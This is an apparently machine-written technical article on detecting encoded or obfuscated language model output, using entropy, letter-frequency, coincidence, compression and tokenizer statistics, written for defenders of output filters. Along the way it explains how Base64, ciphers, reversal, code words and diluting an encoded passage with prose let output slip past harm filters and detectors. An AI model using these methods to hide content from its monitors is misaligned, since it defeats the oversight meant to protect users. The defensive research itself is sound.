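# Detecting that a language model's output is encoded or obfuscated without decoding it

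## What encoded output is and what can be measured without reading it

Encoded output is text from a large language model that carries its meaning in a form other than ordinary written language, such as a standard encoding, a cipher or altered spelling. On request, a model can answer in Base64 (a standard encoding that represents any data using 64 common characters), in a letter cipher, or backwards. The rule that turns the plain text into the encoded text is called the scheme, and anyone who knows it can reverse it and read the answer.

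Companies that run language models often screen the answers for dangerous content, but a screen built for plain language can fail on encoded text. Detection without decoding means trying to identify encoded answers from properties of the text alone, without knowing the encoding scheme. A flag from such a method indicates that the text does not look like ordinary language, but does not establish that the content is harmful.

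### How an output filter works

An output filter, or guard, is a separate program, usually a smaller language model, that takes the user's request and the model's answer and estimates how likely the answer is to be harmful. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a typical recent filter, which assigns a probability of harm to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer. It flags the answer when one token reaches 0.975 or two consecutive tokens reach 0.70, and later tokens cannot reverse that decision. The single-token rule catches very short harmful answers, and the two-token rule catches answers that gradually become harmful. The application using the filter can then stop the answer, replace the rest of it, or let it finish and send it for review.

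Filters differ more in when they check an answer than in what they look for. Some wait for the whole answer, while *SentGuard* (2026) checks each finished sentence as the model continues writing. For outputs, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) defines the target as content that gives users harmful information or advice, with a "controversial" label for cases where reasonable policies differ.

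Harmful and harmless answers about weapons, drugs or malware share topics and vocabulary, as Lenin and colleagues point out, and differ in how specific and usable their instructions are. A filter has to follow the meaning of a text closely to tell them apart. If it cannot turn an encoded answer back into sentences, it has neither the vocabulary nor the instructions to judge, and a low harm score means only that it found nothing.

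### What happens when the filter cannot read

In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this gap on prompts rather than model outputs. They took 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, put each through 19 reversible transformations, and ran the results through two open filters, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and the Allen Institute's WildGuard. In plain text, the filters blocked 98 and 99 of the harmful requests respectively, and 23 and 45 of the harmless ones. Twelve of the transformations were encodings and ciphers such as Base64, hexadecimal and Morse code. On those twelve, WildGuard blocked nothing and Llama Guard blocked only two requests, both in ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet. Every encoded prompt came with a line naming the encoding.

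A filter can fail on encoded text either because it never recovers the content or because it recovers the content and passes it anyway. To tell these apart, Zhang, Feng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the filters' internal activations for plain text, then checked whether it could still pick out harmful requests in encoded form. It could when invisible characters were inserted between the letters, so the filters represented the harmful content internally, yet they still passed about 8 and 7 requests in 100. On the ciphers the classifier gave no usable result, so the cause of those failures is unknown. Another test strongly hints that the filters did not recover the content. When the researchers asked the general-purpose models underlying the two filters to write out the decoded text, one scored zero on twelve of the 19 transformations and the other on fourteen.

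The zeros also mean that neither filter reacted to ciphertext as such, since a filter that did would have blocked some of it, harmful or not. A content filter therefore doesn't detect encoded text unless it is trained to, though some companies do train their production classifiers to block cipher-like text.

These were two filters of seven and eight billion parameters, and stronger ones can read more. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the filters that Anthropic builds for its Claude models, notes that many disguises, including Base64, can be understood without seeing the user's request. So whether an output is unreadable always depends on the filter. A better filter leaves less output unread, but it is hard to see how it could read everything, since a user can always propose a scheme that no filter has encountered.

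Decoding a request before filtering it helps in some cases but still lets many attacks through. *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same group as *Unread or Unenforced?*, tested this on prompts and images by having the protected model restate each request in plain language before the filter saw it. When the harmful text was inside an image, which a text-only filter cannot see, restoring the text raised the block rate from zero to between 67 and 90%. But an attacker who could choose among eleven disguises still succeeded on 68% of the harmful tasks with the strongest filter in place, and on 70% with a second target model. The filters did especially badly on requests disguised as code completion, blocking 18 to 27% of them after decoding, compared with 97.4% of the same requests in plain text.

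Decoding helps when the decoder recovers the message intact. A defender who can't count on that can still check whether the text looks like something the filter could have read, and flag it if it doesn't. A flag mainly means that a "safe" verdict from the filter is very weak evidence that the text is safe.

### Four families of encoded output

*SoK* (2026), a classification of attacks that plant instructions in a model's input, counts as obfuscation anything that changes a text's form but keeps its meaning. Sorting obfuscation schemes by what they do to the characters helps with detection. The phrase "tea at four" will serve as an example.

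**A changed alphabet.** This kind of scheme rewrites text in another set of characters. In Base64 the phrase becomes dGVhIGF0IGZvdXI=, and in hexadecimal, which gives each character a two-digit code, it becomes 74 65 61 20 61 74 20 66 6f 75 72. Binary uses eight zeros and ones per character. These are public standards that programmers use to move data through systems designed for plain characters.

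**Rearranged or substituted letters.** A Caesar shift of three places turns "tea at four" into "whd dw irxu", and reversal turns it into "ruof ta aet". Both keep the alphabet and the spaces but not the words. Reversed text has the same number of each letter as the original, so a detector that only counts letters can't tell them apart.

Some encodings alter the surface of the text. Leetspeak swaps letters for similar-looking digits ("t34 4t f0ur"). Other schemes put spaces between the letters or use look-alikes such as the Cyrillic "а", which looks the same as the Latin one but is a different character to a computer. People can read most of this easily, but filters handle it inconsistently. In tests by Zhang, Feng and colleagues, Llama Guard blocked 85 of 100 harmful requests written in full-width letters (the wide Latin characters that appear alongside Chinese and Japanese text), while WildGuard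 blocked none.

In **fluent concealment**, the text reads as ordinary language but has a hidden meaning. For example, two friends planning a surprise party might agree that "the quarterly report" means the cake, so "the quarterly report will be ready at four" tells them when the cake will be ready.

Statistical signals can detect changed alphabets, moved letters and altered surfaces, because all of these leave marks in the characters. They have almost nothing to detect in fluent concealment. Some evidence for this comes from human writing. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark coded language in 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, from respellings like "w33d" to euphemisms and nicknames. A classifier trained on short character sequences was right about 68% of the posts, compared with about 55% for always answering "no coded language" and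 84% for the best language model. The 68% probably overstates how well character statistics detect fluent concealment, since the posts included respellings as well as code words.

The same problem appears in model outputs. Cunningham and colleagues report that attackers got a model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", which a filter given only the answer cannot detect. They instead used one classifier to judge the answer together with the request. Human testers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts against this design, about half the rate for the older design, which judged the request and answer separately (13 in 695,000). These figures cover all kinds of attack, not just code words. The improvement came from context, which character counts cannot provide.

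Disguising output can also hurt the attacker by making the model's answers less accurate. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that broke up the request and disguised the answer. Cunningham and colleagues find the gap between the two attacks worrying because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

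The boundaries of these families are not sharp. *SoK* also counts phonetic respelling and switching to another language as obfuscation, but a reply that changes language halfway is ordinary writing to anyone who speaks both languages.

### Measuring a text without a key

Several of the signals depend on tokens. Each language model comes with a tokenizer, a fixed program that cuts text into tokens before the model processes it. A token may be a character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pairs in a training corpus until common words have their own tokens (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025, *Broken-Token*). English averages roughly four characters per token, though counts vary by model and language (OpenAI, *Understanding and counting tokens*). Strings that were rare in the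 corpus, such as ciphertext, split into more and shorter tokens.

A detector can use how the text splits into tokens, count its characters, measure its letter frequencies, or check which human language it resembles. It can score the text's predictability with a reference model (a language model used only for this scoring). An engineer can also train a classifier on examples of encoded and ordinary text. All of these methods work because ordinary writing favours certain letters, words and word orders, and most encoding schemes disturb at least one of those patterns.

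Each method produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold that separates suspicious scores from the rest. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* uses the example of a spam filter that gives each email a probability of being spam and sends those above the threshold to the spam folder. For encoded text, a low score can also be suspicious, since ciphertext tends to score high on unpredictability but low on characters per token.

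Suppose a detector screens 1,000 answers, 50 of them encoded, with these invented results:

| | Encoded | Ordinary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 19 | 64 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 931 | 936 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of encoded texts that the detector flags, here 45 of 50, or 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary texts that it flags, 19 of 950, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are encoded, 45 of 64, or about 70%. A more lenient threshold might catch some of the five missed texts but also raise more false alarms. Engineers often choose a threshold based on the false-alarm rate they can tolerate. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, set their thresholds so that the filter would refuse 0.1% of a collection of chatbot conversations.

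The same measures apply to filters for harm. On 12,347 answers from six test sets, the filter by Lenin and colleagues had a detection rate of 80.5%, a false-alarm rate of 14.3% and a precision of 84.1%. Nearly half of those answers were harmful, and the precision would be much lower in traffic with a far smaller harmful share.

### Encoded and harmful are different properties

Many of the encoded answers counted in the table above are there because someone wanted them. A web developer asks for a small icon as a Base64 string to paste into a page. A teacher wants a Caesar cipher for a class puzzle, and a film fan wants the ending in ROT13 so that nobody reads it by accident. Software also uses encoding routinely. For example, OpenAI's *Counting tokens* lists Base64 among the ways a developer can pass an image to a model. Encoding can also protect a model. *Defense against Prompt Injection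 Attacks via Mixture of Encodings* (2025) describes converting outside documents to Base64 before the model sees them, so that the model does not obey instructions planted in them.

Some text can look like encoded output but carry no message. One example is a checksum, a short string that a program computes from a file so that others can verify their copy.

Filters that respond to form can block harmless text along with harmful text. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues wrapped requests in code, Llama Guard 3 still blocked 94% of the harmful ones, but the share of harmless requests it blocked rose from 10% to 61%. *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?* (2026) covers 1,280 sessions in which four models worked on material that could hold a message, in plain text or in ROT13. Provider filters stopped 87 sessions, all with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and all in ROT13, and none of the 512 plain-text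 sessions. Of those 87, 45 involved harmful content and 42 were harmless.

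## Character statistics: entropy, letter frequencies and compression

The signals that take the least computation come from counting characters. In English text, the space, e and t are common, while q and z are rare. Character entropy is the usual measure of this unevenness, and security software already uses it to look for encrypted files and hidden code.

### Calculating character entropy

Character entropy is the average number of bits needed per character, computed from how often each character occurs in the text. The formula is

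H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of the text that one character makes up, and the sum runs over every different character. Text that repeats a single character scores 0. Text that uses k characters equally often scores log₂ k, so hexadecimal can't exceed 4 bits per character, binary can't exceed 1, and Base64 tops out at about 6.

Take "the meeting starts at noon", which has 26 characters including the four spaces. The letter t occurs five times, so its share is 5/26, or 0.19, and it adds 0.19 × 2.38 = 0.46 bits to the sum. The spaces add 0.42, e and n add 0.36 each, and s, a and o add 0.28 each. Five letters occur once and add 0.18 each. The total is 3.35 bits per character. The same calculation on encoded versions of the sentence gives:

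| Form | Text | Characters | Different characters | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | the meeting starts at noon | 26 | 12 | 3.35 |
| Caesar shift of three | wkh phhwlqj vwduwv dw qrrq | 26 | 12 | 3.35 |
| Reversed | noon ta strats gniteem eht | 26 | 12 | 3.35 |
| Base64 | dGhlIG1lZXRpbmcgc3RhcnRzIGF0IG5vb24= | 36 | 24 | 4.38 |
| Hexadecimal | 746865206d656574696e6720737461727473206174206e6f6f6e | 52 | 13 | 3.23 |
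| Binary | 0111010001101000… | 208 | 2 | 1.00 |

Base64 stands out, as one would hope. The other rows are the trouble.

### Where entropy goes wrong

Hexadecimal and binary have lower entropy than the plain sentence, so a detector that flags only high entropy will miss both. Adding a second threshold for low entropy fixes this and also helps with some altered text. For example, spacing out the letters of the sentence (t h e m e e t i n g and so on) makes nearly half the characters spaces and lowers the entropy to 2.65. However, a low threshold can also flag ordinary text, such as a ruled line or a column of zeros.

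A Caesar shift and a reversal don't change the entropy at all, and the proof takes two lines:

- If a scheme always replaces character c with the same character f(c), and never maps two characters to one, then f(c) is exactly as common in the new text as c was in the old, so the sum has the same terms.
- If a scheme only moves characters around, every count stays the same, and H depends on nothing but the counts.

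This holds for every simple substitution and every reordering, so no threshold will fix it. It also holds for leetspeak that replaces every e with a 3, as long as the original text had no 3s.

Short strings can't have high entropy. The entropy of a string of n characters is at most log₂ n, reached when every character is different. A string of 16 characters therefore can't score above 4 bits, and a detector with a threshold of 4.5 can't fire on anything shorter than 23 characters. In *Towards the Detection of Malicious Java Packages*, Ladisa, Plate and colleagues (2022) give the example of the word "bash", which scores 2 bits, while its Base64 form, YmFzaA==, scores 2.75. Both scores are far below that of ordinary English prose. The researchers point out that an attacker could keep entropy low by breaking a hidden string into short pieces or by using an encoding with a small alphabet.

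### Measurements on files and strings

The published measurements come from computer security and cover files and network data, not model outputs. *Wavelet decomposition of software entropy reveals symptoms of malicious code* (Wojnowicz, Chisholm and colleagues, 2016) quotes average entropies from an earlier collection of software: 4.34 for plain text, 5.09 for ordinary executable programs, 6.80 for packed programs (compressed programs that unpack themselves when run) and 7.17 for encrypted programs. The scale runs from 0 to 8 because a byte can take 256 values.

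These averages describe raw bytes, but a language model writes text. If its answer contains an encrypted file, the file appears as Base64 or hexadecimal. Entropy can't exceed about 6 bits per character in Base64 or 4 in hexadecimal, so a threshold of 7 borrowed from these averages would never flag the file.

The 7.17 figure for encrypted programs also reflects the effect of length. Wojnowicz and colleagues compute entropy over chunks that are typically 256 bytes long. A chunk of 256 random bytes averages about 7.17 bits per byte, not the maximum of 8, because some values repeat by chance and others don't appear. If the earlier collection used chunks of the same size, its encrypted programs scored about as high as random bytes would.

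A fixed threshold is a poor idea because the plain-text average of 4.34 is almost the same as the 4.38 of the Base64 sentence in the table. That short Base64 string is clearly unusual next to a plain string of the same length, but not next to a page of prose, so a detector should compare a text with ordinary text of similar length.

In *Measuring Privacy Leakage for IDS Rules*, Ulltveit-Moe and Oleshchuk (2013) found that strings must be about 100 bytes long for entropy to reliably distinguish Base64-encoded random data from plain text. They were studying whether alarms from network monitoring software leak private data, and their test differs somewhat from the one an output filter needs because it measured how much entropy varied within batches of 50 strings. Entropy varied a lot among plain-text strings, which were random passages from a standard English corpus, but was about the same for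 all long random strings. They repeated the test 10,000 times for each length and found that the ranges for plain text and Base64 overlapped below 100 bytes and separated above it. Random data without Base64 encoding could be distinguished from plain text at lengths of 5 bytes or more.

An output filter usually judges one answer, not 50, so the figure is only a rough guide. A calculation suggests it is not far off for a single string, because 100 random Base64 characters average about 5.5 bits per character, more than a bit above the plain-text average. Encoded English is harder to detect because it isn't random. Base64 turns each group of three bytes into four characters, and if the text is all lower-case letters and spaces, the first of the four can only be I, Y, Z, a, b, c, d or e. The groups in the table start with d, I, Z, b, c, c, I, I and b. This restriction lowers the entropy of the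 encoded text and brings it closer to that of plain text.

Averages also depend on how much ordinary text surrounds the encoded part. Wojnowicz and colleagues describe malware authors adding constant padding to bring a file's average entropy below the detection limit. Several paragraphs of ordinary prose around a Base64 passage would similarly lower an answer's average entropy.

### Compressed and encrypted data

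A high entropy score can't be used to tell encrypted text from compressed text. Good encryption produces bytes that look random, since any visible pattern would help someone trying to break it. Compression saves space by removing patterns, so its output looks nearly random too. Both kinds of data use all 256 byte values about equally often, and entropy measures only how evenly those values are used.

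De Gaspari, Hitaj and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Detection of Compressed and Encrypted Data*, compared the entropy of 2,048-byte fragments of compressed and encrypted data. The entropy ranges of zip and rar archives, JPEG images and MP3 audio all overlapped with that of encrypted data. PNG was the only format that entropy could clearly distinguish from encrypted data.

De Gaspari and colleagues then tried stronger statistics, including the chi-squared test, which measures how far the byte counts are from what they would be if all byte values were equally common. This test and two more elaborate test suites did better than entropy on some formats, but all of them were about 50% accurate on files compressed with xz, no better than guessing. A neural network trained on byte frequencies did best overall, with an accuracy of about 82% on 512-byte fragments and 92% on 8-kilobyte ones, although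 it too was at chance on short xz fragments. The researchers advise against basing an automated security action on any one of these methods alone.

Confusing encrypted data with compressed data does little harm if the goal is only to flag text that a content filter can't read, since the filter can read neither. The difference matters more when deciding how to handle the flagged text. An encrypted message and a web developer's compressed icon can both appear in an answer as a long run of Base64 with similar entropy. The start of the string sometimes shows which it is, since a PNG image in Base64 always begins with iVBORw0KGgo, but anyone who wants to disguise a message can put those characters in front of it.

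### Comparing letters with a language

Entropy ignores which character is common and asks only how uneven the counts are. A letter-frequency test brings the identities back. The chi-squared test works here too, with the expected counts taken from a language instead of from an even spread:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

The sum runs over the letters of the alphabet. In English, e makes up about 12.7% of letters, t 9.1% and q about 0.1%. With those frequencies, the 22 letters of "the meeting starts at noon" score about 14, and the Caesar-shifted version scores about 500. Around 400 of that comes from the three q's in "phhwlqj" and "qrrq". The expected number of q's in a text this short is 0.02. The reversed sentence also scores about 14.

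Comparing a text's letter frequencies with those of English catches substituted letters, which entropy misses, but not rearranged ones. It also catches Base64 and hexadecimal, whose letter frequencies are very different. It can catch some text with altered characters, such as a digit inside a word or a Cyrillic look-alike, if the detector gives those characters a very low expected frequency instead of skipping them.

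In 1918, the American cryptologist William Friedman proposed a simpler version, which counts how many letters of a string are among the ten most common in English (E, T, O, A, N, I, R, S, H and D). These make up 73.9% of English letters but only 38.5% of random ones. Of the 22 letters in the meeting sentence, 20 are on the list, against 7 in the shifted text. Pommerening (1999) calculated the error rates in *Some Statistical Properties of Languages*, lecture notes on breaking ciphers. For 10-letter strings, a rule that flags four or fewer common letters would flag 67% of random strings and 2.4% of English ones. For 20-letter strings, a limit of ten would flag 90% of random strings and 1.9% of English ones. A test on 2,000 ten-letter pieces of Kipling's novel *Kim* came out close to the calculation.

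Ladisa and colleagues tried a similar comparison using relative entropy, Σ p log₂(p/q), where p is a character's share in the string and q its share in English. Unlike plain entropy, it rises when characters that are rare in English are common in the string. They hid malicious code in ten popular Java libraries and tested how well different filters picked out its strings. One piece of hidden code ran a shell command containing a Base64 string. A filter that kept only the highest-entropy strings caught the command, but only 1.3% of the strings it kept were malicious. Adding the comparison with English raised that share to 45.3% and still caught the command.

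In another piece of code, the important string was a web address, but the letter filter discarded it because its domain name was made of English-like words. A string can have letter frequencies similar to those of English without being prose.

The test also needs a table for the right language. Pommerening's list of common letters for German differs slightly from the English one, and a language with another script needs an entirely different table.

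### The index of coincidence

One letter statistic works without a table. The index of coincidence is the probability that two letters picked at random from a text are the same:

IC = Σ n(n − 1) / N(N − 1)

Here n is the number of times a given letter occurs and N is the total number of letters. If all 26 letters are equally common, the expected value is 1/26, or about 0.038. English letter frequencies are uneven, so matches are more common, and the course chapter *Index of Coincidence* gives a value of 0.0667 for English. A declassified NSA paper calls text "flat" if its letters look random and "rough" if they don't.

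Like entropy, the index depends only on the letter counts, so the same two-line proof shows that a Caesar shift or a reversal leaves it unchanged. The meeting sentence scores 0.082 in all three forms, which is somewhat high because the sentence is short and has five t's. The index does detect ciphers that change their rule as they go along, such as the Vigenère cipher, in which a keyword sets how far to shift each letter. An e can then become different letters in different places, which flattens the peaks in English letter frequencies.

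Simple substitution doesn't change the index of coincidence, so a reviewer can combine the index with the letter-frequency test to tell what kind of scheme to expect without decoding the text. A text that fails the letter-frequency test but has a normal index of coincidence probably went through a single fixed substitution, while one that fails both has gone through something more complicated.

Pommerening, in *The Distribution of the Inner Coincidence Index*, tested how much text the index needs to distinguish language from random letters, using 2,000 pieces each of an English novel, a German novel and random letters. At 100 letters, about 99% of the random texts scored below 0.0473, while the lowest English text scored 0.0481 and the lowest German one 0.0517. A single threshold therefore separated both languages from nearly all the random texts, which would not have been possible by comparing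 the texts with English letter frequencies. A hundred letters is about twenty words, so most answers are long enough for this test.

On 26-letter pieces, the index separates English from random letters much less well. A threshold low enough to flag only 5% of the English pieces would catch about half of the random ones, and a threshold that catches 95% of the random ones would flag half of the English. Random letters are also the easiest case to detect. A Vigenère cipher with a short keyword leaves the letter frequencies somewhat uneven, so its texts fall somewhere between random and English.

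### Letter pairs and triples

Reversed text passes every test so far because they all ignore order. To catch it, a detector has to look at which letters are next to each other. In English, "th" is the most common pair and "ht" is rare, and u almost always follows q.

Pommerening's lecture notes describe a scoring rule for telling English from random letters. Each pair of neighbouring letters is weighted by the logarithm of how often it occurs in English, or zero if it almost never occurs, and a text's score is the sum of these weights. In a test on 2,000 ten-letter pieces of *Kim* and 2,000 random strings, flagging every score of 11 or less caught 1,964 of the random strings (98%) and wrongly flagged 86 of the English pieces (4.3%). Counting common letters had caught about two thirds of random strings at that length. The rule worked about as well for German and French, each with its own table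 of pairs.

The notes also apply the rule to a real Caesar cipher, the six-letter ciphertext FDHVDU. Of the 26 possible shifts, the correct one, which gives CAESAR, scored highest at 7.7. The best wrong one scored 5.9, and the margin is small because the text is so short.

Letter pairs are the natural test for rearranged letters, but the 98% figure doesn't carry over to reversed text. Random strings differ from English in both letter and pair frequencies, whereas reversing English leaves its letter frequencies unchanged. Some common pairs survive reversal, since "er" becomes "re" and "es" becomes "se", which are also common. Triples help because "the" becomes "eht" and "ing" becomes "gni", which hardly occur in normal words. But there are 17,576 possible triples, compared with 676 pairs, so a short text contains only a tiny sample of them, and a single unusual name can shift the score.

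Pair and triple tests therefore detect more kinds of encoding and obfuscation than the other methods in this section. They respond to a changed alphabet, to substituted or rearranged letters, and to most other changes in the surface text, but they miss messages hidden in fluent text.

### Compression ratio

A detector can use a compression program instead of a table of frequencies. The compression ratio is the size of the compressed text divided by its original size. Programs such as gzip replace repeated strings with references to earlier occurrences and give common characters shorter codes. English prose repeats words and uses some letters more than others, so a long text usually compresses to less than half its size.

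Base64 text compresses less than plain English. If the encoded data is random, each 8-bit character carries 6 bits of information that no program can remove, so the compression ratio (compressed size divided by original size) stays at 75% or higher. Base64 of English compresses further, but still less than the English itself, because the same word can become three different strings depending on where it falls in the groups of three bytes, and the program finds fewer repetitions. Hexadecimal doubles the length of a text without adding information, so a long hexadecimal passage has roughly half the compression ratio of the original. A detector therefore needs both an upper and a lower limit on the ratio, as it does for entropy.

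Plain compression doesn't detect reversed text, even though it depends on the order of characters. If "the" appears forty times in an answer, "eht" appears forty times in the reversed answer, and the program saves just as much space. The same is true of a Caesar shift. Plain compression therefore detects encodings that change the set of characters used, and little else.

Giving the compression program some English first helps it distinguish plain English from encoded text. The detector compresses a sample of ordinary prose, then compresses the same sample with the answer added at the end, and counts the extra bytes. Plain English adds few bytes because the program can point back to words in the sample. A reversed or shifted answer adds more because the program finds almost nothing in the sample to reuse. The extra bytes are a rough measure of how predictable the answer is to someone who knows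 English.

The method fails on very short texts because gzip adds 18 bytes of overhead to everything it compresses. The meeting sentence, for example, would be longer after compression than before.

### The alphabet-share test

The most direct check for Base64 is the alphabet-share test, which computes the fraction of a text's characters that belong to the Base64 alphabet and flags the text if that fraction is high enough. The alphabet consists of the 26 capital letters, the 26 lowercase letters, the ten digits, + and /, with = as padding at the end.

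The system in *Recursive Language Models for Jailbreak Detection* (Shavit, 2026) screens a model's inputs, not its outputs, and first checks whether the text looks like Base64. The text passes this check if, after some cleanup of its spaces, it has a minimum length and a minimum share of Base64 characters. If it also decodes successfully, the rest of the system analyses the decoded version.

The decoding step is necessary because ordinary English also has a high share of Base64 characters. Every English letter is a Base64 character, so only spaces and punctuation lower the share. The meeting sentence scores 22 out of 26, or 85%, and 100% if the detector strips out the spaces first. No threshold on the share alone can pass normal sentences and still catch Base64 that comes with a few words of introduction. A decoding check solves this for Base64, but it requires knowing the scheme, which the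 method was meant to avoid.

A detector can sharpen the test without decoding by applying it only to unbroken runs of, say, 40 characters or more. Base64 normally has no spaces, and runs that long rarely occur in prose, though web addresses can reach that length. The detector can also check the mix of character types within a run. The Base64 version of the meeting sentence has 13 capitals and 6 digits among its 36 characters, in an order no writer would use.

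The share of characters that belong to an encoding's alphabet works much better as a test when that alphabet is small. Only six letters, a to f, are also hexadecimal digits, and they make up about 32% of the letters in English text, while a hexadecimal string scores 100%. Binary is even easier to detect. A high-entropy threshold misses these encodings, so the two tests complement each other. However, a plain column of numbers also scores 100% as hexadecimal.

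## Tokenizer statistics: counting characters per token

A tokenizer's vocabulary consists of character sequences that were frequent in its training corpus, so it can serve the same purpose as the table of common letter pairs in a letter-pair test. The fewer of these sequences a text contains, the lower its characters per token, which is its length in characters divided by its number of tokens.

### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

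Byte-pair encoding began in the 1990s as a way to compress files by replacing frequent pairs of bytes with a single unused byte. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted the method to words, so that a translation system with a fixed vocabulary could build a rare word from smaller pieces.

Their program starts with every word split into single characters. It counts each pair of neighbours, merges the most frequent pair into a new unit wherever it occurs, and counts again. The developer decides in advance how many merges to make. The demonstration in the paper uses four words: "low" occurs 5 times, "lower" 2 times, "newest" 6 times and "widest" 3 times. Without the marker that the researchers add to the end of each word, the first seven merges are:

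| Merge | Pair | New unit | Times the pair occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | es | 9 |
| 2 | es + t | est | 9 |
| 3 | l + o | lo | 7 |
| 4 | lo + w | low | 7 |
| 5 | n + e | ne | 6 |
| 6 | ne + w | new | 6 |
| 7 | new + est | newest | 6 |

When two pairs are equally common, the program takes the one it comes to first.

After these merges, "newest" is a single token. "Lowest" wasn't on the list, but the tokenizer builds it from "low" and "est", so its six letters take two tokens, or three characters per token. Reversed, it becomes "tsewol", which contains none of the merged sequences and takes six tokens, or one character per token. Characters per token can therefore detect reversed text, which entropy and letter frequencies can't.

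Current tokenizers have vocabularies of 100,000 tokens or more, so even ciphertext contains fragments that match a token by chance. In *Understanding Secret Leakage Risks in Code LLMs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran every two-character combination of 76 letters, digits and symbols through the tokenizers of two coding models. Two lower-case letters tended to stay together as one token, as did two capitals, two symbols, or a letter and a symbol. Most other mixtures, such as a digit next to a letter, tended to split. This helps explain why Base64, which mixes capitals, lower-case letters and digits, splits into so many tokens. A Caesar shift of lower-case prose stays in lower case, so more of its pairs remain single tokens.

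### A test on 120,000 prompts

Zychlinski and Kainan, of the software company JFrog, tested the method on prompts, not on model outputs. They collected 19,816 English prompts from seven public datasets, on subjects ranging from the video game Dota 2 to ethical decisions. They encoded each prompt in five ways: 8-bit binary, Base64, a Caesar shift of three, reversal and leetspeak. Including the originals, they ran about 120,000 texts through the tokenizers of four model families.

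One worked example is a 613-character passage from Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the English into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After a Caesar shift, the same 613 characters take 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The threshold for this tokenizer is 2.92, so the detector flags the cipher but not the original.

For each tokenizer, Zychlinski and Kainan chose the one threshold that best separated the originals from all the encoded texts together. They then computed the accuracy for each encoding separately:

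| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Threshold | Base64, Caesar, leetspeak and binary (each) | Reversed | All five together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 151,000 | 2.69 | 99.6% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4o | 200,000 | 2.92 | 99.6% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 128,000 | 2.71 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemma 3 | 262,000 | 2.81 | 99.4% | 99.1% | 99.7% |

Reversed text was slightly harder to detect than the rest, probably because some common fragments survive reversal. Of the four tokenizers, the one with the smallest vocabulary did best and the one with the largest did worst. Four are too few to establish a pattern, although a larger vocabulary does have room for more odd fragments.

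The researchers chose the thresholds on the same prompts they used to measure accuracy, which normally inflates results. Fitting one number to 120,000 texts should cause very little inflation on similar prompts. A bigger concern is that ordinary text from other sources may differ a lot from the text in these seven datasets.

### The false-alarm rate behind the accuracy

The paper doesn't give a false-alarm rate, but its accuracy figures are enough to infer one. Each comparison has 19,816 originals and the same number of encoded texts, so an accuracy of 99.6% with GPT-4o's tokenizer means about 159 mistakes among 39,632 texts. These mistakes include both encoded texts that the detector missed and originals that it wrongly flagged.

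Base64, a Caesar shift, leetspeak and binary look so different that the detector is unlikely to have missed equally many of each. It is much more likely that it missed almost none of them, and that the same 159 wrongly flagged originals account for the mistakes in all four comparisons. The inferred false-alarm rate is therefore 159 out of 19,816, or about 0.8%. Even if this reasoning is wrong, the rate can't be above roughly 0.9%, because the wrongly flagged originals can't outnumber the mistakes.

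The other columns fit this inference. The 99.4% accuracy on reversed text means about 238 mistakes. Subtracting the 159 falsely flagged originals leaves about 79 missed reversed prompts, or 0.4% of them. Across all five encodings, the detector would then make 238 mistakes in about 119,000 texts, which matches the table's 99.8% accuracy. The same steps give inferred false-alarm rates of 0.8% for Qwen 3, 0.4% for Llama 3.2 and 1.2% for Gemma 3.

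A rate of 0.8% is low for a research classifier but high for a filter applied to every answer. It is eight times the 0.1% refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues allowed for their filter at Anthropic.

### Short and mixed texts

Zychlinski and Kainan plotted the share of prompts flagged at each length and concluded that the method works from about three tokens. That is plausible for catching ciphertext, but an average over so few tokens is unreliable for ordinary text. The question "Is it ok?" has nine characters and four tokens, one for each word and one for the question mark. Its average of 2.25 characters per token is well below the GPT-4o threshold because its words are short.

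In a long answer, ordinary prose can raise the average enough that an encoded passage goes undetected. If an answer contained the King passage once in English and once in cipher, it would have 1,226 characters and 422 tokens, and its score of 2.91 would be barely low enough to flag. With two English copies and one in cipher, the score would rise to 3.34 and the answer would not be flagged. Zychlinski and Kainan therefore also suggest scoring short runs of tokens separately.

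### Chinese, Arabic and a second tokenizer

The method fails on ordinary Chinese and Arabic, which score about the same as encoded English. In the University of New Mexico's online tokenizer guide, *How LLMs read* (2026), a 43-character Arabic sentence takes 19 tokens with GPT-4o's vocabulary, or 2.3 characters per token. The same request in Mandarin has 13 characters and takes 12 tokens. A Chinese character often stands for a whole word or syllable, so one character per token is efficient in Chinese.

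Zychlinski and Kainan's fix adds a second tokenizer, from OpenAI's older model GPT-2, whose vocabulary comes almost entirely from English text. Computers store a Chinese character as three bytes, and GPT-2's tokenizer often has no token for the whole character, so it splits the bytes across several tokens. As OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* describes, decoding one of these tokens by itself doesn't recover the character. It usually produces a placeholder symbol. The three characters 你好吗 ("how are you?") take six tokens, and each decodes to at least one character, so the decoded pieces total at least six characters, twice the length of the original.

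The test is the ratio

Σ length(decode(t)) / length(text)

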